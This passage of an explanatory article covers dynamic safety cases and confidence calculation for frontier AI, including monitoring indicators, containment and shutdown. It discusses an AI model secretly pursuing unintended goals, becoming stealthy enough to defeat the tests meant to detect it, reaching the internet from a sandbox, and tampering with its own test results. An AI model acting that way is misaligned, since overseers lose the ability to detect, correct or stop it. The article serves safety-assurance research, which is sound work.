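# Dynamic safety cases and confidence assessment for frontier AI

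## What is a safety case, and why would it need updating and a confidence grade?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release the system. A reviewer then checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence behind those arguments, and the scope within which the case applies. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise, so the developer must explain why its test results and good practices are enough, not just list them.

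Safety cases come from Britain. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction in the UK nuclear industry to 1965, and *Regulatory reform*, a page by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces them to the Nuclear Installations Act of that year. In other hazardous industries, assurance traditionally meant following set design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because a firm could follow every rule without examining the safety of its system as a whole. After the chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976, European law on major industrial hazards extended safety cases beyond nuclear power. Aviation, rail and the car industry later adopted them.

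Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Some critics argue that a safety case can give false assurance, since a good one is very hard to write and hard to review.

Researchers published the first proposals for safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024, and the body now called the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear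 power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what a safety case might look like for one kind of harm, the misuse of an AI model for cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even without safeguards. A developer whose model has the capability needs a different argument, for instance that safeguards prevent the model from causing the harm.

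The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which breaks a top-level claim into sub-claims. A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. An argument is the reasoning that links sub-claims or evidence to the claim above them. Evidence can be a test result, an expert's report, an audit or a mathematical proof. Claims become more specific further down, and those at the bottom, called leaf claims, are supported directly by evidence. Evaluators cannot measure "unacceptable cyber risk" directly, but they can check the leaf claim that a model scored above a cybersecurity apprentice on a particular set of tasks.

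Three kinds of step connect the levels:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together make up the whole.
- Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. An evaluator might argue that a model is bad at finding software flaws because it failed a test of finding them.
- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence to a leaf claim.

Each step follows only if an assumption holds. The substitution above, for example, works only if the test resembles real conditions. People who use CAE state such an assumption in the case as a side-claim.

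The top-level claim in the cyber template is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split it into one claim about conventional attacks and another about novel ones. Developers can list the conventional attacks that matter and test for them. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators turn that scenario into exercises, such as retrieving a hidden string of text from a target system, and compare the model's score with a threshold.

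Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues instead ask for evidence that, after release, the developer will monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when it finds one, and be able to take the system offline quickly in an emergency. Even an argument from inability therefore depends partly on the company's conduct.

### The seven-day fragment

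Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the template attaches evidence to a very broad claim without an argument connecting them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) had already filled in some of the missing steps. Its expanded version includes the claim that the developer will detect a novel type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. Those seven days are divided among three sub-claims.

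| Stage | Sub-claim | Time allowed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Incident monitoring detects every novel attack | 1 day | Adequate monitoring of the system, its uses and the wider threat landscape |
| Revision | The developer updates the safety case after detection | 5 days | A written protocol for revising the case |
| Shutdown | The developer takes the AI offline once the top-level claim has become false | 1 day | A successful test of the emergency protocol |

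The details are hypothetical. Barrett and colleagues invented them for illustration and do not offer the fragment as a strong argument.

The times in the three sub-claims add up to seven days (one plus five plus one), but the sub-claims do not yet prove the claim above them, because a delay between activities would push the total past seven days. The argument therefore needs a side-claim that the three activities run in sequence without delay. If the three sub-claims and the side-claim are all true, the seven-day limit must hold. Writing the assumption down also lets a reviewer challenge it directly.

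The limit matters because another part of the expansion concerns how much damage an attack could do in a week. Barrett and colleagues start from the claim that no novel attack has caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. They use this in place of a claim about the future, that a novel attack using AI will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. The two periods do not quite match. The historical period starts at detection, while the seven days in the fragment include the day allowed for detection, so the historical comparison leaves out any damage done before anyone notices the attack.

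The fragment also assumes that the developer can switch the system off. Goemans and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for a model whose files are public, since anyone may have copied them. A safety case for such a model would need to cover a much longer period.

### Doubts about the fragment

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence for a claim, for example on its quality. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim.

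The seven-day fragment has two defeaters. The first, D1, is that past novel attacks, carried out without AI, went undetected for many weeks. Barrett and colleagues use it against the evidence for one-day detection, so it is an undermining defeater. If monitoring missed such attacks before, a favourable report on monitoring deserves less trust. D1 could also be a rebutting defeater against the sub-claim itself, that monitoring will detect *every* novel attack within a day. Barrett and colleagues think D1 would quite likely survive investigation, since attackers work hard to avoid detection.

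D2 concerns the last of the seven days. The evidence for a prompt shutdown is a successful test of the emergency protocol, which supports the sub-claim only if a side-claim holds, that the test represents real conditions. D2 is the objection that managers under pressure to keep the system online may not follow the protocol. This rebuts the side-claim and so undercuts the step from the test to the sub-claim. Even a perfect test puts no revenue at stake, so it is weak evidence of what executives would do when a shutdown would cost them a great deal.

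Both doubts closely resemble concerns in the original template, where Goemans and colleagues warned that novel attacks could cause harm faster than monitoring could catch it and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They left the remedies to whoever writes a full case.

### A case can become false after approval

A safety case describes a particular system in a particular setting, and either can change after the decision-maker has signed off. This is manageable in traditional engineering. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a fixed specification, so the argument for its safety stays largely settled until the design changes. AI models are different, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, and some only after release.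 Fine-tuning (further training on new data) can change a model's behaviour, as can scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through long tasks. A supplier may also update a model without telling the companies that build products on it, so that the system in use is no longer the one reviewers approved.

Users and attackers change as well. A test may show that a model cannot help a novice with the tools available one year, but someone may publish better ones the next. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues therefore give the safety case a limited life. The sketch includes one margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and another for additional training. Once improvements use up those margins, the developer must prepare a new case.

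A safety case can need revision because its authors have learned more, as well as because the system has changed. OpenAI at first judged only that its model Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover unknown security flaws and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them, without a human directing the individual steps. A safety case for such a model cannot rely on a cyber inability argument.

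Safety engineers have long treated the safety case as a document to maintain from early development until the system's retirement. Feakins and colleagues criticize most frontier AI work for using the term without this ongoing maintenance, and mainly to justify a finished model at release. There are signs that this is changing. OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing all affected training at once if a new problem could invalidate a safety case, according to 卜's Chinese-language news report on the company's September guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Cârlan and colleagues had already proposed a more complete approach in 2024, a dynamic safety case management system (DSCMS), which Lee and colleagues cite among the emerging ideas for continuous assurance.

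In the seven-day fragment, five days are for revising the safety case. The case therefore depends on the developer being able to revise it in that time, and if the developer cannot, one of its premises no longer holds.

### A yes-or-no claim hides its support

The other problem exists even on the day of approval. The claim "Deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk" is either true or false, and a decision-maker can't tell from the wording how strongly the argument supports it, because the wording would be the same whether D2 was unlikely or almost certain. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own template, which treats claims as binary, so that a claim with some support counts as 100 per cent true. They suggest attaching probabilities to the claims and carrying them up through the argument, which Barrett and colleagues try to do.

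Barrett and colleagues want to measure confidence, the degree of belief that the argument supports its claim. This is easy to confuse with a probability stated in the claim, and they use a weather forecaster to show the difference. The forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow. Past records show that one in twenty of the forecaster's predictions of sun were wrong. If that record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can add that they are 95 per cent confident in the forecast. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the forecasting is, and it would still be a separate figure if the forecast itself were a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of sun.

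A safety case can contain both a risk estimate and a level of confidence in the argument for it. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer claims that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. Suppose a reviewer has 95 per cent confidence in the argument for that claim. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the argument fails, in which case the one-in-ten-million figure is unsupported, though the true risk might still be low. When the claimed risk is very small, doubt about the argument can easily matter more than the claimed figure.

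Barrett and colleagues express the relationship as P_dss = f(P_c, P_conf), where P_dss is the overall belief that the deployed system will be safe, P_c is the probability of safety stated in the claim, and P_conf is confidence in the argument. They do not specify f, so the formula shows only that overall belief depends on both quantities. A developer can make a very strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk at all, and accept lower confidence in the argument for it. Alternatively, it can make a weaker claim and defend it with higher confidence, for instance that the probability of losses above a stated sum stays below a stated limit.

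The analogy is weakest on where the 95 per cent comes from. A forecaster can calculate it from thousands of past days, but safety cases for frontier AI are only a few years old and offer no comparable record. Other industries avoid part of this difficulty with standards such as ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, which specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI had no equivalent when Barrett and colleagues wrote, so developers had to decide for themselves how much was enough. To judge this, Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby had developed for safety-critical systems in general.

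## How would a safety case be kept up to date?

A confidence figure is of little use if the system has changed since the safety case was written. Aviation engineers worked on this problem before AI developers did. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a dynamic safety case, in which the results of safety monitoring lead to changes in the argument. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) develops the idea with the example of an aircraft that taxis itself, using an optical sensor and a neural network to follow the runway's centreline.

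They are concerned about practical drift, in which people gradually relax safety margins to improve performance. Suppose an airport wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so its operators let them stray further from the centreline before the automatic guidance disengages. This breaks a requirement that the original safety case stated as a claim. As long as no aircraft leaves the runway, people see only the better performance and may relax the next margin too.

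Denney and Pai try to catch drift with indicators. Each has a metric, a threshold, and an exposure, which is the time or number of events over which engineers measure the metric. In the taxiing example, the safety target allows one runway overrun per million taxi operations, so the metric is the number of overruns, the threshold is one, and the exposure is a million operations.

An overrun count gives a late warning, because the accident has to happen first. Denney and Pai therefore also define indicators for the barriers that prevent accidents. One counts how often the neural network's guidance fails to disengage when it should, which can reveal a weak barrier before an overrun happens.

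Aviation has long used such measures, called safety performance indicators (SPIs). Engineers later proposed them for checking the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, and UL 4600, an American safety standard for such vehicles, includes them.

A breached threshold shows which part of an argument may have failed, but Denney and Pai point out that it does not show how much the risk has changed. A claim can fail while the system remains safe, for instance because a margin was wider than necessary. They therefore link indicators to a model of how accidents happen as well as to the argument, so engineers can recalculate the risk from new measurements. Frontier AI developers would find this step hard to copy, because the taxiing example starts from a target of one overrun in a million and a known set of barriers, and few AI harms have either.

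### Checkable arguments and the DSCMS

Cârlan and colleagues applied these ideas to frontier AI with their dynamic safety case management system (DSCMS). This description is second-hand, from Lee and colleagues, who present the DSCMS as a way to revise a safety case systematically and partly automatically over time. They report that Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a cyber safety case template and used SPIs and checkable safety arguments to connect claims with live data.

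A checkable safety argument links its parts to data about the system, so that software can flag the claims that a change affects. For example, a developer could link the leaf claim about a model's score on cybersecurity exercises to a record of which model version evaluators tested and which tools it had. If an engineer later gives the deployed model a new tool, the record no longer matches and the software flags the claim. The new tool may not make the model more dangerous, but evaluators tested the model without it.

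A safety performance indicator (SPI) can show that a system's results are getting worse even though the system hasn't changed, perhaps because attackers have learned to use it better. A developer needs both an SPI and a version check, since a version check would miss the attackers' progress and an SPI might take months to reflect the effect of a new tool.

Software can compare version numbers and follow links between claims, but a person still has to judge whether an old test supports a claim about a new model.

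### The update loop, step by step

Combining indicators with a linked argument gives a general procedure:

1. The developer attaches an indicator and a threshold to a claim.
2. Monitoring staff collect the measurements and record changes to the system.
3. Software flags the claim when a measurement crosses the threshold or the evidence no longer matches the system.
4. Software follows the links upward and marks every claim that depends on the flagged one.
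5. Reviewers decide whether the problem is real and how much of the argument it undermines.
6. The developer revises the case, restricts the system, or does both.

The seven-day fragment can illustrate this, with an invented indicator for its one-day limit on detection. The metric is the time from the start of a novel attack until the developer detects it, the threshold is 24 hours, and the exposure is every novel attack that comes to light. If investigators find that monitoring took three days to detect one attack, that single case disproves the sub-claim, because the sub-claim covers every novel attack.

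The three stages now add up to nine days (three plus five plus one). The seven-day claim is no longer supported, but it is not yet false, because the developer might revise the case in less than the five days allowed. The argument about financial losses is also weaker, because its historical comparison leaves out damage done before detection, and that period has grown from one day to three. This in turn casts doubt on the top-level claim that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

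Reviewers could then cut the time for revision to three days, which restores the total of seven, if a timed drill shows that the developer can meet the new limit. They could instead defend a nine-day limit with a new argument about losses. If the case includes confidence figures, they could lower the one for detection. None of these changes would fix the monitoring, so the developer might also withdraw the tools that the attackers used until a better monitoring system has passed its tests.

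The indicator counts only attacks that somebody eventually found, so if monitoring missed every attack, there would be no measurements and the indicator would not be breached. Past novel attacks went undetected for many weeks, so even a very bad reading could arrive weeks late. The developer could get faster readings by simulating attacks with known starting times, though these would cover only the kinds of attack that its testers can invent.

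### The case that must revise itself

One of the fragment's claims is that the safety case is revised promptly, so a developer could give that claim an indicator too, with a threshold of five days from detection to an approved new version. A review that took longer would then breach the safety case.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six part-time reviewers needed three months, or about four person-months of work, for a single round of comments on a published case. They were outsiders and had to reconstruct much of the background themselves. A developer revising its own case, with the claims already linked to data, should be much faster, but it would have only five days and would be dealing with an attack at the same time.

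The order of the stages adds to the pressure. In the fragment, the developer spends up to five days revising the case and only then takes the AI offline, so a known attack may continue during the revision. If the developer paused the system first, the exposed period would fall from seven days to two, one for detection and one for shutdown. A slow revision would then keep the service offline for longer but would no longer prolong the attack. But every false alarm would also interrupt the service, and managers already have strong commercial reasons to resist a shutdown.

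### Safety after each update

Lee and colleagues turn the general idea into a reusable argument, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its top-level claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. To support it, a developer shows that:

- engineers followed a formal procedure for making the change and can reverse it,
- the new version does no worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, by a test of statistical significance,
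- the SPIs remain within limits that the developer declared in advance, and
- an audit trail records who rechecked and approved the new safety case.

Lee and colleagues want every piece of evidence to carry a date and a link to earlier versions. The software they sketch for this would have a builder that updates the case after each round of design or testing, a validator that lets regulators or other outsiders check it, and a registry that stores the approved versions.

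The benchmark comparison is the weak part of the pattern. A small test can easily fail to find a significant difference even when the new version is worse. Lee and colleagues use a stricter method elsewhere in the same paper, which requires the developer to set the largest acceptable difference beforehand and show that the actual difference is smaller.

Even that would not stop gradual decline if developers compared each version only with the one before. Suppose each of ten updates raised the rate of harmful answers by 2 per cent, too little for the tests to detect. After all ten, the rate would be about 22 per cent higher, although every version had passed its comparison. Denney and Pai avoid this kind of practical drift by measuring against the level of risk that the authorities originally approved, and AI developers could do the same by keeping the first approved version as a permanent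 comparison. The pattern has also had little practical testing. Lee and colleagues' own case study, of an AI model that helps to score bids for government contracts, uses a different pattern.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, who approach the problem from the reviewer's side, want developers to state how long a safety case should hold and what would invalidate it sooner. Re-evaluation triggers would include a model update, a jump in capability and a change in who uses the system or for what. The developer would also set measurable limits on the case's validity, linked to the model version, the setting and capability thresholds. These conditions would help most with changes the developer makes itself, because it knows when it has updated a model or opened it to new users. Capability jumps are harder to catch, because somebody has to measure the capability before the trigger can work.

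### What developers have committed to

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Each set of tests supports a named claim about either the model's stealth or its situational awareness, meaning its grasp of its own circumstances. The links an update loop needs are therefore largely in place.

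The case lacks a clear account of when its evidence stops being valid. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that concern it. If a model stays under an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the dangerous level. The reviewers object that DeepMind is working to improve some of these capabilities, because situational awareness makes a product more useful. They want the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

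Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that the tests can stop working over time. A model that becomes stealthy enough will defeat a test for stealth, and they found no plan for detecting when this happens. An SPI based on such a test would then stay below its threshold even as the model became dangerous. DeepMind may not have meant the document to be relied on this heavily, since the reviewers could not establish whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

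Company policies at the time were often vague about what should follow from a bad result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, including DeepMind, against 65 criteria drawn mainly from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Such wording lets a company cross a threshold and still do nothing. The scores measure written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse.

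OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 are firmer, although OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Under the guidelines, a training run must pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority safety alert within a set time. Each of the senior leaders who review the safety documentation can veto the run. A separate team member must also look for gaps in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

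The automatic pause works much like an SPI with response time as its metric, but it applies to alerts in general rather than being tied to a particular claim. The documentation must cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring, each of which could involve dozens of claims, so someone would still have to work out which claim an alert had put in doubt.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards at three stages: research, use within the company and release to outside users. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It trains them without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A separate mechanism halts a research model's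 output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The internet rule comes closest to a dynamic safety case. It implies a specific claim, that models in training cannot reach the internet, and a threshold of zero. Stopping the job is only the protective half of the loop. The developer must also trace which other claims relied on containment, such as a claim that a model could not have tampered with its own test results. The 35 seconds is much shorter than the full day that the seven-day fragment allows for shutdown, but it is measured from when someone gives the order. For a public product, deciding to give that order is likely to take longer than the shutdown.

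### Harms that nobody foresaw

Indicators only track risks that someone thought to measure, so a developer that watches for cyberattacks and biological weapons may have no indicator for other kinds of harm. Its safety case would then look sound even while such a harm spread. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

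Developers can narrow this gap. Denney and Pai mention a method in which engineers search for defeaters and then build an indicator for each one, which extends monitoring to any doubts that critics can raise. Indicators can also track outcomes instead of causes. A count of runway overruns includes overruns whose causes no engineer had imagined, and an AI developer could similarly track total losses from incidents involving its model. However, outcome measures reveal a problem only after it has caused damage. Aviation could learn from its accidents one at a time, but Stelling and colleagues warn that some AI harms could be irreversible or global.

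A different reply is to rely less on foresight and more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it whatever the cause. In the seven-day fragment, shutting the model down works against any attack that depends on the model, once somebody notices the attack. Backups and strict limits on what an AI system can access help even if nobody notices. This reply seems right, but it changes what the safety case has to prove. A hospital's ability to restore its records after an attack depends on the hospital, and an AI developer has little control over it and little evidence about it.

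### Starting before release

Feakins, Habli and colleagues criticise how AI researchers have used dynamic safety cases, which Habli helped to propose. They accept that the frontier AI literature includes monitoring after release, but argue that it contains far too little about development. They compare AI models with aircraft engines. Manufacturers test engines, for example by checking what happens when a bird strikes one, but an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its dangers throughout the design, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A safety case for an AI model should likewise record decisions made before and during training, such as changing the training data to limit what the model learns about weapons, or rejecting a design whose reasoning people could not follow.

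The criticism is fairer to some than to others. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they counted design and training as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss these earlier stages, but only briefly. OpenAI's guidelines go further because they apply to training itself. They reportedly include checking training data and fixing exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating.

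Starting a safety case early gives a developer more ways to respond when a claim fails. Once a model is released, the developer can restrict it, withdraw it or argue for a weaker claim. During training, the developer can still correct the data or exercises that caused the problem. A case that begins at release may also lack a record of the choices made during training, which reviewers would need to trace a failed claim to its source.

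## How can confidence in a safety case be calculated?

A breached indicator shows which claim needs another look, but a decision-maker also wants to know how strongly the whole argument supports its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020) includes a way to calculate this. They first check whether the argument is sound, then search for defeaters, then judge the doubts that remain. They calculate a figure only if the case passes these steps.

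### Soundness before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, count an argument as sound when the sub-claims and side-claim in each step together guarantee the claim above them, and the evidence is strong enough for reviewers to treat the leaf claims as true. Some steps will never be fully deductive, which Bloomfield and Rushby tolerate if the developer records the gap as an assumption or a residual doubt.

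People who build a safety case tend to favour evidence that the system is safe, so in the second stage they and their critics look for defeaters. A claim targeted by a defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it, until someone refutes the defeater, fixes the problem or accepts what is left as a residual doubt.

In the third stage, assessors estimate the risk from each residual doubt, based on how likely the problem is and how much harm it would do. One such doubt is that a system designed, for good reasons, to survive two faults could always suffer a third. Small doubts can also add up, so ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool may be acceptable where a hundred would not be. The aim is an "indefeasible" justification, in which no credible remaining doubt could change the decision.

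The seven-day fragment does not yet meet this standard for calculating confidence, because D1 and D2 are both unresolved. To illustrate the calculation, Barrett and colleagues assume that only a minor doubt about the speed of detection remains.

### How much the evidence adds

The obvious measure of support is P(C|E), the probability that claim C is true given evidence E. However, this can be high simply because the reviewer already believed the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare it with P(C), the reviewer's belief before seeing the evidence. One of their measures takes its name from John Maynard Keynes:

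Keynes(C,E) = log( P(C|E) / P(C) )

Suppose a reviewer is already 88 per cent confident that a developer can revise its safety case in five days, and a written protocol raises this to 90 per cent. The protocol scores 0.02, the natural logarithm of 90/88. If an audit of the monitoring raises confidence in one-day detection from 30 to 60 per cent, the audit scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 60/30. The audit is much stronger evidence by this measure, although the reviewer ends up less confident in detection than in revision.

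Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example from software testing, using invented probabilities. Their starting figures imply a 98.5 per cent chance that the software is correct before testing, which rises to 99.5 per cent after it passes its tests. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the starting figures. The test result is weaker evidence than 99.5 per cent might suggest, because incorrect software would also have passed about a third of the time.

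A second measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false: log( P(E|C) / P(E|¬C) ). It is useful for D2, the doubt about whether managers would shut the AI down. A successful test of the emergency protocol scores close to zero, because it is almost as likely at a company whose managers would hesitate as at one whose managers would not.

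Bloomfield and Rushby do not set a minimum score. They expect practitioners to choose one that suits the system, and would accept an informal judgement that takes prior belief and counterclaims into account. Barrett and colleagues add that the method does not explain how experts should estimate the probabilities.

### Two rules for combining confidence

Once the evidence has passed this test, P(C|E) becomes the starting figure for each leaf claim. To combine these figures, suppose that a claim C must be true if sub-claims S1 to Sn and a side-claim W are all true. The probability of C is then at least the probability that all of them are true.

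If they are independent, this joint probability is their product:

P(W) × P(S1) × … × P(Sn)

The other rule works with doubt, which is one minus confidence. The argument can fail only if at least one of its parts is false, and the chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. This "sum of doubts" gives a lower limit on confidence:

P(C) ≥ 1 − [doubt(W) + doubt(S1) + … + doubt(Sn)]

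Barrett and colleagues apply both rules to the seven-day fragment with illustrative figures.

| Stage | Confidence from evidence | Confidence in side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The argument also includes the side-claim that no delay occurs between the stages, which has a confidence of 0.8. The product rule gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum of doubts gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues read as zero. This means that the rule cannot guarantee any confidence in the seven-day claim, not that the claim is false.

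The sum-of-doubts limit holds however the doubts are related, although Barrett and colleagues wrongly state that it assumes independence. Take two doubts of 0.2 each. The chance that at least one is justified is 0.4 if they can never both be justified, 0.36 if they are independent, and 0.2 if they are always justified together. The sum, 0.4, is never too low, and it is exact only when the doubts are mutually exclusive.

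The product rule requires the stages to be independent, which is unlikely in the fragment. As Barrett and colleagues point out, the same budget and staff may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. A company that underfunds one may well be slow at the others. When the stages tend to succeed together, the chance that all three succeed is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

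Both rules make high confidence very hard to reach. For 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven elements would need about 99.3 per cent confidence if all were equal. In an argument with 100 elements, each would need about 99.95 per cent. Such a figure would be hard to justify for a forecast of what executives will do under pressure.

The rules also penalize thoroughness. Every added claim that is at all uncertain lowers the calculated confidence, so a developer that writes down its assumptions gets a lower score than one that leaves them out. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the score for a more careful argument, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce.

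### Matching the rule to the argument

By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. They had come to think no single rule could suit every argument, because sub-claims can support a claim in different ways. They show how much the choice of rule matters by applying several rules to the same three confidence figures, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Result |
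|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average | 0.85 |
| One covers everything the others cover | Highest single figure | 0.90 |
| Independent lines of support for the same claim | One minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

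The choice of rule can therefore matter more than the confidence figures. It also gives a developer that wants a high score a reason to call its evidence independent.

The approach in the last row of the table is the most promising for frontier AI, because it lets confidence rise as the developer adds evidence. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer looks for novel attacks by analysing dark web chat groups and using intelligence from companies' security teams. Suppose each source alone justified a confidence of 0.6 in detection. The combined figure would be 1 − (0.4 × 0.4), or 0.84, if the sources were independent, but it would stay at 0.6 if both missed the same attacks. The developer would therefore need a side-claim that the sources are diverse, and doubt about that claim could cancel the gain. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, two lines of evidence that justify 95 and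 90 per cent confidence combine to give 99.5 per cent, but 90 per cent confidence in the side-claim reduces this to about 89.5 per cent, less than the stronger line gives alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby also rework the seven-day fragment. They treat its stages as a chain in which each depends on the success of those before it. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is the probability of detection, times that of revision given detection, times that of shutdown given both. This formula doesn't require the stages to be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the sub-claims are already worded conditionally, so the product of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, about 0.22, is exact. However, they leave out the side-claim about delays, and including it brings the figure back to 0.17. The product is also exact only if the assessors chose their figures as conditional probabilities.

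For more complex relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables, each with a table showing how its probability depends on other variables. A network could show the developer's safety budget influencing all three stages. However, someone has to supply the tables, and no automatic method can derive the network from a safety argument, because the argument does not record these dependencies.

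Dempster-Shafer theory lets a reviewer leave some belief uncommitted. This distinguishes evenly balanced evidence from scarce evidence, either of which may lead a reviewer to give a claim a probability of 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the theory a poor fit for Assurance 2.0 because researchers disagree about how to combine evidence within it, and because methods based on it are meant to assess an argument's soundness and strength at the same time.

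Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a related system called subjective logic, in which an opinion about a claim consists of values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. They too distinguish between kinds of support, using one operation for claims that must all hold and another for independent evidence about a single claim.

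### Updating the figure from monitoring

None of these rules alone connects confidence to the indicators of a dynamic safety case, and Barrett and colleagues left that connection to future work. Bayes' theorem is a simple way to make the connection, as an example with invented probabilities can show.

Suppose the developer of the system in the seven-day fragment regularly tests its monitoring with simulated attacks, and an alarm sounds if any of them goes undetected for more than a day. A simulation is an imperfect guide to real attacks, so assume that the alarm has a probability of 0.05 if the detection claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. Confidence from the evidence for detection starts at 0.6. After an alarm it becomes:

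(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.13

If the test raises an alarm and the other figures stay the same, the product for the whole fragment falls from 0.17 to 0.04. If there is no alarm, confidence in detection rises to 0.74 and the product to 0.21. An alarm changes the product much more because it would be rare if the claim were true, while a test without an alarm is fairly likely whether or not the claim is true.

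Even if a long run of tests without alarms raised confidence from the detection evidence to 1, total confidence would still be only 0.29, because the doubts about revision, shutdown and the side-claims would remain. The calculation assumes that an alarm does not affect confidence in the other stages. If a staff shortage caused the alarm, reviewers should lower the figures for those stages too.

Later work supplies parts of this link. Herd and colleagues can calculate an opinion from counts of favourable and unfavourable evidence. With their usual settings, 18 passed tests and no failures would give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and each further test would change both. The system in *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) goes further towards continuous updating by comparing an AI's behaviour with predictions and repeatedly revising its estimates of risk. But it assigns the risk to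 datasets, hardware and models, not to the claims of a safety case.

### The dispute over the numbers

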